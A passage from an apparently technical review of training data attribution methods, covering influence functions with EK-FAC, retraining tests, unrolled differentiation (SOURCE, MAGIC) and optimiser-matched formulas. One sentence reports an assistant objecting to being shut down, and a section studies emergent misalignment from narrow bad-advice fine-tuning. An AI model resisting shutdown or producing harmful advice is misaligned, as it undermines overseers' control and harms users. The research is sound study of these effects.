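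Leaving out training tokens with energy above 1.5 or 1.8 reduced the loss of general abilities and changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 2.6 points. With a threshold of 1.0, the model learned far less of the new task, because this also removed many ordinary tokens. Even the higher thresholds did little to prevent erosion. On MMLU questions, training on worked maths solutions still gradually shifted probability from the answer letters to openings such as "To solve this".

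Changing the response format worked better. Ren and colleagues first taught a model to answer MMLU questions in one format, then trained it on GSM8K in either the same format or a different one. Its ability to follow the MMLU format dropped substantially when the formats matched but mostly remained when they differed. Swapping the formats reversed the pattern, which is good evidence that the interference depends on the format. As in the DPO experiments, the theory predicted which intervention would help, but not how many points it would gain.

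Earlier training can also make later learning harder. During training on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed, a model's output layer passed a progressively weaker learning signal to the rest of the network for maths, coding and general question-answering tasks. Later checkpoints learned those tasks more slowly, and restoring the original output layer partly reversed the slowdown. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, the decline in the signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the benefit of restoring the layer, so it predicts where restoring the layer helps most, but not the exact gain.

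The same score can also be used to choose training examples. In one retrieval test, Ren and colleagues translated English questions into four languages and tested how well each method found the translations. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, their score found 62.5% for MMLU and 60.0% for GSM8K. HyperINF, an influence-function method, did better on MMLU (69.4%) but worse on GSM8K (37.0%). The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on the 5% of GSM8K examples that their score ranked highest. The model reached 63.6% accuracy, versus 61.0% for a random 5% and 58.7% for examples selected by LESS, a gradient-based method. Compared with the retrieval test, the 2.6-point gain over random selection is more direct evidence that the score predicts the effect of training.

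## Tracing a language model's outputs to its training text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text. In principle, the influence function that Koh and Liang applied to image classifiers can also show which passages led to a particular output z′, by scoring each passage z as ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). For a large model, this takes too much computation, because it requires inverting the Hessian H, which has billions of rows, and computing the gradient of every passage in the training text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximates both steps with a feasible amount of computation and applies the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

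### The size of the Hessian

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian has 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which would fill about 11 billion terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its number of rows.

Like Bae and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues replace H with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, G + λI, which is always invertible but just as large as H. The scores estimate the PBRF, a small penalised adjustment of the trained weights, instead of the result of retraining.

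LiSSA, the series method that Koh and Liang used, avoids storing the matrix, but it can need thousands of steps and has to start again for every query. A query is a prompt and its completion, and the score estimates how much a training passage raises the completion's log-probability.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to train networks faster. One of its two simplifications is to ignore interactions between the weights of different layers, so each layer has its own block of the curvature matrix, which we can invert separately.

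The other simplification concerns the block itself. A layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix to produce an output s. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is aⱼdᵢ, where dᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output i. The entries of the block are averages of products of two such gradients. K-FAC replaces each of these averages with a product of two simpler ones:

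average of (aⱼaₗ · dᵢdₖ) ≈ average of (aⱼaₗ) × average of (dᵢdₖ)

The two sides would be equal if the inputs and the output gradients were statistically independent. We can then compute the whole block and its inverse from two small matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients. To multiply a layer's gradient V by the inverse, we only need to compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

Suppose a layer has a single weight and processes two kinds of token equally often, one with a = 3 and d = 1 and the other with a = 1 and d = 3. The weight's gradient, a × d, is 3 both times, so the true curvature is its square, 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a², which is 5, by the average of d², also 5, and gets 25. Because the influence score divides by the curvature, it would be just over a third of its correct value.

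EK-FAC, which adds an eigenvalue correction to K-FAC, fixes this kind of error. It keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC block, a set of perpendicular directions in the space of the layer's weights, and measures the average squared gradient along each one. In the example this gives exactly 9. In a real layer the directions are also approximate, and the correction doesn't fix them. Grosse and colleagues set the damping λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

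A language model uses the same weights to process every token, so the gradient of a passage is a sum over its tokens. For a passage of 512 tokens, the average squared gradient is 512 times that of one token if the terms are unrelated and average to zero, and 512² times as large if they are identical. Real passages fall between these extremes, probably at different points for different directions in weight space, since the topic of a passage stays the same while its grammar varies from word to word. Grosse and colleagues find the eigenvectors as if tokens were independent, then measure the eigenvalues using the full sums.

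### Storage for one layer

Ignoring bias terms, we can work out the saving for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, as in GPT-2 medium.

| Stored for the layer | Numbers | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.2 million | 17 megabytes |
| Exact curvature block | 17.6 trillion | 70 terabytes |
| K-FAC | 17.8 million | 71 megabytes |
| EK-FAC | 22.0 million | 88 megabytes |

EK-FAC needs about 800,000 times less storage than the exact block. It still needs 5.25 times as much storage as the weights: 4 times for the output directions, 0.25 times for the input directions and 1 times for the eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues therefore split each layer's block into smaller blocks for their largest models.

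They also compute influence only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. They treat the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. The score of a passage that affects the output mainly through attention could therefore be too low.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids computing the inverse Hessian. The method considers many sets of weights near the trained ones, giving more probability to those that fit the training data well. A passage supports the query if weights with a low loss on the passage also tend to have a low loss on the query, which the method measures by the covariance of the two losses.

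A model with one weight shows why sampling can replace the inverse. Suppose the average loss over n examples has curvature H, and we sample weights with probability proportional to e^(−total loss). The samples then have variance 1/(nH). If the losses on the passage and the query have slopes g and q, the covariance of the two losses across the samples is gq/(nH). This is exactly the influence estimate for removing the passage, so we can get the estimate from the samples without computing H.

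A covariance exists even when the Hessian has no inverse, as long as the samples stay near the trained weights. The method's developers say it is limited to about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion weights, and they have no settled way to choose the sampler's settings.

### Searching the training text

EK-FAC requires the compute-intensive part of the curvature calculation only once per model. But a simple search would also have to compute gradients for the whole pretraining corpus for every query. Doing this once costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars.

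One approach first filters the candidate passages with TF-IDF, a standard search score that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Computing influence for only the top 10,000 passages takes little time, but it biases the results because passages that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording are left out. If two queries have different influential passages, the filter may be the only reason.

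Query batching avoids the filter. The gradient of a training passage doesn't depend on the query, so one computation can serve many queries, as long as the queries' gradients fit in memory. To save space, Grosse and colleagues multiply each layer's query gradient by the inverse curvature and approximate the result with a matrix of rank 32. For the layer above, this means storing 164,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. In their tests the compression hardly changed the scores. They searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens this way. That was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some passages with higher scores.

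### What the scores were compared with

Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the PBRF instead of retraining, on several small networks and a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and both did better than the plain gradient inner product in every test. For the language model, they approximated the PBRF by running many steps of Adam on its objective, without being sure of getting close to the minimum.

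They did not compare scores with the PBRF on their three larger models, with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion weights. They also did not establish how well the PBRF describes training, and they expect it to miss sudden reorganisations inside a network. Their findings on the larger models are therefore patterns in the scores, and showing whether these patterns hold for training itself requires separate evidence.

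The scores come from the four pretrained models, but many of the queries were answers from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. At best, a high score helps explain how pretraining made such an answer possible. It does not explain how fine-tuning affected why the assistant gave that answer rather than another.

### Abstraction and model size

The most consistent pattern was that influential passages had a less literal connection to the query in larger models. In one query, the assistant objects to being shut down. For the model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages share short strings of words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but are otherwise barely related to it. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage is from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

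Other queries gave similar results:

- For a school maths problem about selling clips, a top passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over clips in a lift accident. For the largest, it was a worked calculation of how many friends some people have.
- For a joke answer about Canadian politics, the smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the query, such as the name of a rock band. The largest model's top 50 included political satire and fake news articles.
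- For two queries translated into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that mattered most for the original query had almost no influence on the smallest model. Their influence grew with model size.

Simple facts were an exception. For a query about how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

These comparisons depend on reading individual passages, which the researchers selected to some extent. They left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, but they don't know whether such cases are errors. In some examples they showed the second- or third-ranked passage. The Korean and Turkish results involve less judgement because they compare scores for a fixed set of passages.

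The scores were also spread over many passages. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If these estimates are right, removing one passage would usually change the probability of the completion only slightly.

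### Word order

Grosse and colleagues were surprised to find that a training passage had noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When they reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero. For example, a passage that names George Washington before mentioning the office would have almost no influence on how the model completes "The first President of the United States was".

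A partial explanation is that these models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the reversed passage teaches them to produce the office after the name. A person who learned either sentence could answer both questions. The result suggests that the model stores the two directions largely separately, but without retraining we can't rule out that the reversed passages help in a way the score doesn't capture.

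### Removing a phenomenon and retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence scores on models small enough to train repeatedly. They used GPT-2-type models with 125 or 356 million weights and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. For a chosen property, either a grammatical phenomenon or a fact, the procedure was:

1. Separate the training sentences that contain the property from the rest.
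2. Train one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences.
3. Test both models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Keep the pairs on which only the full model prefers the correct sentence, since it presumably learned these from the removed text.
4. For each of these pairs, rank the training sentences by how much more they influence the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Count how many of the top ten are sentences with the property, a measure called Precision@10.

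The researchers ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences using three scores, which differ in how they treat curvature. Gradient similarity ignores it. TrackStar, from the 2024 work on fact tracing in an 8-billion-parameter model, estimates it by averaging products of gradients from the actual training text and the queries. It then gives less weight to the directions that dominate the queries' gradients, because these tend to reflect what all the queries have in common. K-FAC uses the layer-by-layer approximation described above, with labels that the model samples from its own predictions. For all three scores, the researchers compressed the gradients with random projections and scaled them to the same length.

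Existential "there" allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". A negative polarity item such as "anymore" needs a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Wh-island pairs contrast "Which girls ran?" with "Which ran girls?". Reflexives must match their subject, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself". The table gives the results for the largest training set. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

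| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, filtered model (%) | Gradient similarity, Precision@10 (%) | TrackStar, Precision@10 (%) | K-FAC, Precision@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

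K-FAC did best on all four, but for reflexives seven of its top ten sentences came from outside the target group. The polarity item results come from only 33 pairs. The researchers trained each model with a single random seed, so small differences may not be meaningful.

Facts were harder. The property was now a relation, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and the researchers removed sentences that mention both names, along with many that mention only one. On facts with enough support in the text, this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% for one trained on a corpus of openly licensed text. Only 261 and 52 facts, respectively, met the condition that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model didn't. Even on those, Precision@10 reached at most 26% and 35%, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC.

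### Keywords and partial cues

The keyword search BM25 scored 100% on reflexives and roughly matched the best influence method on wh-islands. It did worse than the best method on the other two phenomena and on facts. Its perfect score on reflexives is probably due to the test's design. The two sentences in a reflexive pair may differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for a single word, and almost any sentence containing that word has the property being tested.

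For facts, the same subtraction hurts BM25. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France", so a sentence about France scores about as well as one about both Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that BM25 finds the text that states a fact better than gradient methods do.

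They then examined K-FAC's misses, most of which were related to the phenomenon without containing it. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but connects a boy with a masculine pronoun. For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as a place name and a date. The researchers attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

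They think influence functions find relevant training text on average, but that this text often lacks the property being tested, and that how often depends on the phenomenon and the size of the model. As with fact tracing, the experiment can't show whether retrieving text without the property is an error, since the model may have learned reflexives partly from sentences about boys and their knees.

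Sindlinger and colleagues also tested some of the approximations. With the same compression, the eigenvalue correction raised average precision on the four phenomena only from 55.9% to 56.1%, so plain K-FAC did almost as well on these models. Query batching with rank-32 gradients gave different scores from the versions with random projections, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75 over a small set of queries. Either form of compression could have caused the difference. The effect on retrieval was smaller, with query batching at most 6 percentage points behind the best version.

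### Retraining without the sentences a method selects

A more direct test is to remove the sentences that an influence method ranks highly and see what the model fails to learn. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using five models with about 67 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. They wanted to know how models learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't contain it.

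They used EK-FAC to score every training sentence by its effect on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. The target gave most weight to pairs that the model got wrong or barely got right. They used handwritten rules to set aside sentences containing the phenomenon, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order. For comparison, they removed the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

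Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon and all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged across phenomena from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The researchers measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they hadn't used for scoring. Removing the 60,000 sentences most similar in vocabulary, according to BM25, also lowered accuracy less than removing the selected sentences did.

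The effect was also specific. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but lowered accuracy on any other phenomenon by only 0.3 points. The selected sentences often had part of the relevant structure, meeting the conditions in the handwritten rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group. This is good evidence that partial cues like those in K-FAC's misses can matter to the model, although the two studies used different models and corpora.

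The largest drops call for some caution because they mostly occurred on phenomena that the original models had barely learned, such as one on which they scored 31%, well below chance. If the model gives the two sentences in many pairs similar probabilities, a small change in those probabilities can reverse many of the results. For the five phenomena with enough examples, removing 60,000 sentences that do contain the phenomenon lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. But Dai and colleagues drew the direct sentences at random, chose the indirect ones for their high scores, and left many direct sentences in the corpus, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is more useful in general.

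The experiment also tests only the direction of the effect. The researchers didn't compare the size of each drop with a predicted size, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately the scores predict the effect of retraining.

### How far the methods agree

The choice between methods would matter little if they gave nearly the same ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal activations or attention patterns, two used text embeddings from a separate model, and three used word overlap.

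Methods that used the same kind of information largely agreed on which training documents resemble each other, but only moderately on how influential each document was. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little. The level of agreement varied with the task but was stable across models, so the disagreement seems to come from the methods rather than from any one model. The study used no retraining, so its results don't show which ranking is closer to the truth.

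Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such different methods have often done about equally well in practice because they may agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict which document in a pair one method scores higher, using the difference between another method's scores for the same two documents.

This test overlaps with rank correlation. With one input and no constant term, the classifier can do little more than follow or reverse the other method's order. Its accuracy is then close to the share of pairs on which the two methods agree, which Kendall's rank correlation measures on a different scale. A correlation of 0.2 means the methods agree on 60% of pairs. We would therefore expect better-than-chance accuracy on pairs even from two weakly correlated rankings.

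### Selecting bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check scores on larger models, and for fine-tuning instead of pretraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice on a single subject, such as careers.

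They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B using LoRA adapters. Another model rated its answers to 44 questions, and answers with very low ratings counted as misaligned. They scored each training example by comparing its gradient with one that contrasts the model's misaligned answers with its acceptable ones. They repeated each retraining experiment 12 times with different starting values and data orders.

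After training on all the career advice, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned, and removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The differences were larger with much smaller training sets. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, made up to 60% of answers misaligned, while another selection of the same size made only about 20% misaligned.

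The scores were also informative between the extremes. The researchers sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally fell from the most influential group to the least, though not at every step. Compared with training on a random selection, misalignment was about 20 points higher for the top group and about 20 points lower for the bottom group. Because the scores predicted the approximate order of the retrained models, this experiment is closer to a test of prediction than of retrieval.

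A plainly harmful training example can have little effect on how the model behaves elsewhere, so retrieving harmful examples is different from predicting their effects. A further experiment separates the two more clearly. The training data were half good advice and half bad, and the researchers compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without using the fine-tuned model. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

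Part of the difference may come from how much the model learns from the examples in general. Training on the least influential 20% also made the model learn the narrow task less well, lowering the share of bad answers on the trained subject from about 95% to just under 80%. EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, so the inverse curvature added little here.

For other models, Paulo and colleagues used gradient similarity because it takes much less computation. They tested ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion weights. In all of them, removing the most influential 20% of the data left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential 20%. Scores from one model also helped to filter data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores.

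The largest models in any of these retraining checks are the Qwen models with 14 billion weights, but the researchers retrained only small adapters on a few thousand examples and didn't use EK-FAC. The largest model retrained from scratch in these studies has 356 million weights, about 1/146 the size of the largest model that Grosse and colleagues examined. When researchers pretrained a model again without the sentences that EK-FAC had selected, they used one with only 67 million weights.

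## Differentiating through a whole training run

The EK-FAC scores in the previous section are computed from a model's final weights, so they don't account for when an example appeared, how long training lasted or which optimiser made the updates. Unrolling follows an example's effect through the training run, from the step that used it to the last step. It doesn't assume that training converged, and it is meant to predict the result of actual retraining instead of the PBRF.

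### Carrying a change to the end of training

Suppose we repeat a run with the same starting weights and the same batches, but leave example z out of step k. We can estimate the effect as follows:

1. Leaving z out shifts the weights after step k by d = (η/B)∇L(z), where B is the number of examples in the batch.
2. At the next step, both runs subtract η times a gradient. The gradients differ by about Hd, where H is the Hessian of that batch's loss, so the shift becomes d − ηHd, or (I − ηH)d.
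3. Each later step multiplies the shift by its own factor of this form.
4. At the end of training, the dot product of the shift with the output's gradient gives the change in the output.

Putting these together for a run of T steps,

change in f ≈ (η/B) ∇f(w_T)·(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{k+1}) ∇L(z; w_k)

If training used z more than once, we add up the estimates for each use. In a direction with curvature c, each later step multiplies a shift in the parameters by 1 − ηc. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks to about 0.003% of its size over 100 steps, while one in a direction with curvature 0.01 keeps about 90%. The effect of an early example therefore survives mainly in flat directions.

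The one-weight model from the section on image classifiers shows how this works. We train it on the numbers 10, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, starting from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The curvature is always 1, so each step halves any earlier shift in the weight.

| Step | Example | Weight after the step | Change made by the step | Share left at the end | Effect on the final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
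| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | +5.00 | 1/8 | +0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1/4 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.75 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.25 |

Without the 10, the final weight is 2.125 instead of 2.75, which is exactly the predicted drop of 0.625. If the 10 had come last, removing it would have lowered the final weight by 3.94. An influence function computed at the minimum doesn't depend on the order of the data, so it gives the 10 the same score in both cases.

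### Leaving out the later steps

TracIn, which sums gradient inner products over training, leaves out the factors for later steps. In the table, it would use the column of changes made by each step and credit the 10 with +5, eight times its effect on the final weight. Those changes add up to 2.75, the total movement of the weight. Pruthi and colleagues prove a matching result for the loss. If each step uses one example, the exact reductions credited to the examples add up to the total reduction during training. TracIn approximates these reductions, but later steps may have undone much of them.

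The accounting is also less exact in practice. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe training on one example at a time as unrealistic because it would be far too slow. With batches, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples, so TracIn divides its first-order estimate instead.

Calculating the score at every step would also require replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may reduce accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. When they searched for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one.

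### Approximating the run in segments

Exact unrolling has long been impractical for large models because it needs the weights from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model on which anyone was then known to have tried it had 300,000 weights. The paper's method, SOURCE, approximates the product of factors using a handful of checkpoints.

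SOURCE divides training into segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same within each one. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. The factors in a segment of K steps then multiply to about e^(−ηKc) in a direction with curvature c. An example may appear at any step in the segment, and adding up the effects of all its possible positions replaces the inverse curvature 1/c in the influence function with

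(1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c

If training runs forever, this multiplier becomes 1/c, so the ordinary influence function describes a run that never ends. For a shorter run, the multiplier behaves much like damping with λ = 1/(ηK). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1. At a curvature of 0.01, the undamped multiplier would be 100, while SOURCE gives 9.5 and damping gives 9.1. At a curvature of 0.1, the two are further apart, with SOURCE giving 6.3 and damping giving 5. The damping term, which Koh and Liang added to make the Hessian invertible, can therefore also approximate the effect of limited training time.

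If a model trains on one dataset and then another, SOURCE multiplies the first dataset's contribution by e^(−ηKc) for the second stage. This factor represents forgetting, which an influence function computed at the final weights cannot separate out.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million weights, using six checkpoints and three segments in most experiments. With scores from a single trained model, it had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK, influence functions with EK-FAC, and representation similarity. With scores averaged over ten models, it was best on every task except CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. Its advantage was clearest in settings where influence functions should do poorly, such as networks trained for only three passes through partly corrupted data. On those networks, influence functions did worse than TracIn, while SOURCE still did best.

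Every method's correlation fell sharply when the test removed one example instead of a large group. SOURCE predicts an average over the random choice of batches, so it doesn't describe an example's effect in a particular run. Its practical version takes about as much computation as running EK-FAC once per checkpoint.

### Replaying training backwards

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in April 2025, calculates the exact derivative of the final model's output with respect to the weight given to each training example. It fixes the model's initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the same example weights always produce the same model. It then differentiates the output through the entire training run.

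The calculation goes backwards:

1. Take the gradient of the query's output with respect to the final weights.
2. Load the weights and batch from the last step, and calculate how much each example in the batch contributed to the output through that step.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the weights before the step, which in plain gradient descent means multiplying by I − ηH.
4. Repeat for each earlier step, then add up each example's contributions.

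In the one-weight example, this means filling in the table from the bottom, with the share left at the end going from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One backward pass gives the effect of every training example on one query. The same procedure works for Adam if the state at each step includes both the model's weights and the optimiser's running records.

Storing every state would take too much memory for a large model. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores a small number of states and recomputes the others as needed. The number of states held at once grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

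An exact derivative is still a poor forecast if it changes abruptly as the data change. MAGIC therefore needs a smooth training procedure, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and it can take work to find a version that is. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in Adam's update to stop the derivatives from becoming too large. They also found that treating the model's weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point was enough to make training smooth, but the scores then leave out the effect of any data used before that point.

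### Tests with the randomness fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for the best existing method. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data using LoRA adapters. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses on exam questions, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were no better than guessing.

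MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the losses well, which the LDS doesn't test. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

The correlation fell as they removed more data, up to 20%. In the one-weight example, each score predicts the effect of a single removal exactly, but removing both the 10 and the 1 lowers the final weight by 0.75, and the sum of their scores is a drop of only 0.125. The score for the 10 depends on the step on the 1 still halving its effect, and the score for the 1 depends on the step on the 10 having already raised the weight to 5. Neither condition holds when both examples are removed. Removing half the data is an extreme case, but the same kind of interaction makes linear predictions less accurate for larger deletions in a real network.

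### What a fresh run would do

Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts. The first is the squared difference between the forecast and the average output over training runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance of the output between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can reduce. Fixing the random choices in training makes this variance zero, so a perfect score becomes possible.

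The comparison with 0.25 therefore somewhat favours MAGIC. TRAK and EK-FAC are meant to predict how models respond to the data on average, and even a perfect prediction of that average would miss how a particular run differs from it. This probably explains only part of the large gap, but the test doesn't measure how well each method predicts the average.

MAGIC's tests remove an example by setting its weight to zero and leaving all the others in the same batches, but someone who deletes an example and retrains would normally reshuffle the remaining data. In the one-weight example, the effect of removing the 10 was −0.625 in one order and −3.94 in another, so a correct prediction for one order would be a poor prediction for the other.

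Vary and colleagues estimated the training noise for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. It is so large that even a perfect forecast of the average would explain only about 23% of the variance between the outputs of individual new runs. A fixed-seed forecast made for an old run can't do better on a new one unless the two runs happen to respond alike.

Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would estimate the average response, and if the prediction for each seed were perfect, the average would be too. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore regard the fixed-seed problem as harder. They discuss this averaging but don't test it. Each seed would need its own training run and a backward pass for each query.

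### Formulas for the wrong optimiser

Many methods that follow the training run are less exact than MAGIC. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divided their errors into three classes:

- Configuration errors occur when the formula doesn't match how training worked, for example because it assumes a different optimiser or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations in the calculation, such as using a first-order expansion.
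- System errors come from rounding and from GPU operations that don't give identical results each time. These also affect retraining, so a better attribution method can't remove them.

They found that system errors were relatively small and that the main configuration error came from the optimiser. Most of these methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even for models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v.

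Suppose the averages cover only the current step. If a weight's gradient is 3 with an example in the batch and 2 without it, m/√v is 1 both times, so removing the example has no effect on that weight. The SGD formula would predict a change in the step equal to the learning rate. Real averages cover many steps, so removing the example does affect the weight, through both m and v, and keeps affecting later steps.

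Deng and colleagues derived a formula called AdamW-influence that carries the shifts in the weights, m and v forward together. It needs about three times as much computation per step as the SGD version. To test it, they removed an example from one training step, kept the rest of the run the same and measured the change in loss on other inputs. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes for models trained with AdamW.

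| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
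| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The AdamW formula did better in every case. The largest relative improvement was for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, but it is the least useful because both correlations are close to zero. For Llama, the formula roughly doubled the correlation at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest it still left most of the ranking unexplained.

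The researchers then trained the small networks with SGD and found the opposite. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula's correlation was 0.71 and the AdamW formula's was 0.05. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on matching the formula to the optimiser, and that the AdamW formula has no general advantage.

These tests measure the effect of removing a text from one training step. GPT-2 saw each text three times, so they don't show what would happen if the model had never seen the text. They give less direct evidence about deleting data than Ilyas and Engstrom's tests do.

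### Learning rate and remaining steps

According to Deng and colleagues, once the formula matches the optimiser, most of the remaining error depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps left. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, so the first-order expansion leaves out more, and these errors add up over the remaining steps. On the MNIST networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at the highest of the three learning rates they plotted.

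The two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x shows the effect of the learning rate. We start from a = b = 1, take two gradient steps on the example x = 1, y = 2, and ask how the output at x = 3 would change if we skipped the first step.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the second step | 0.84 | −1.38 |
| Output change, unrolled estimate | −0.60 | +5.41 |
| Output change, true | −0.60 | +1.58 |

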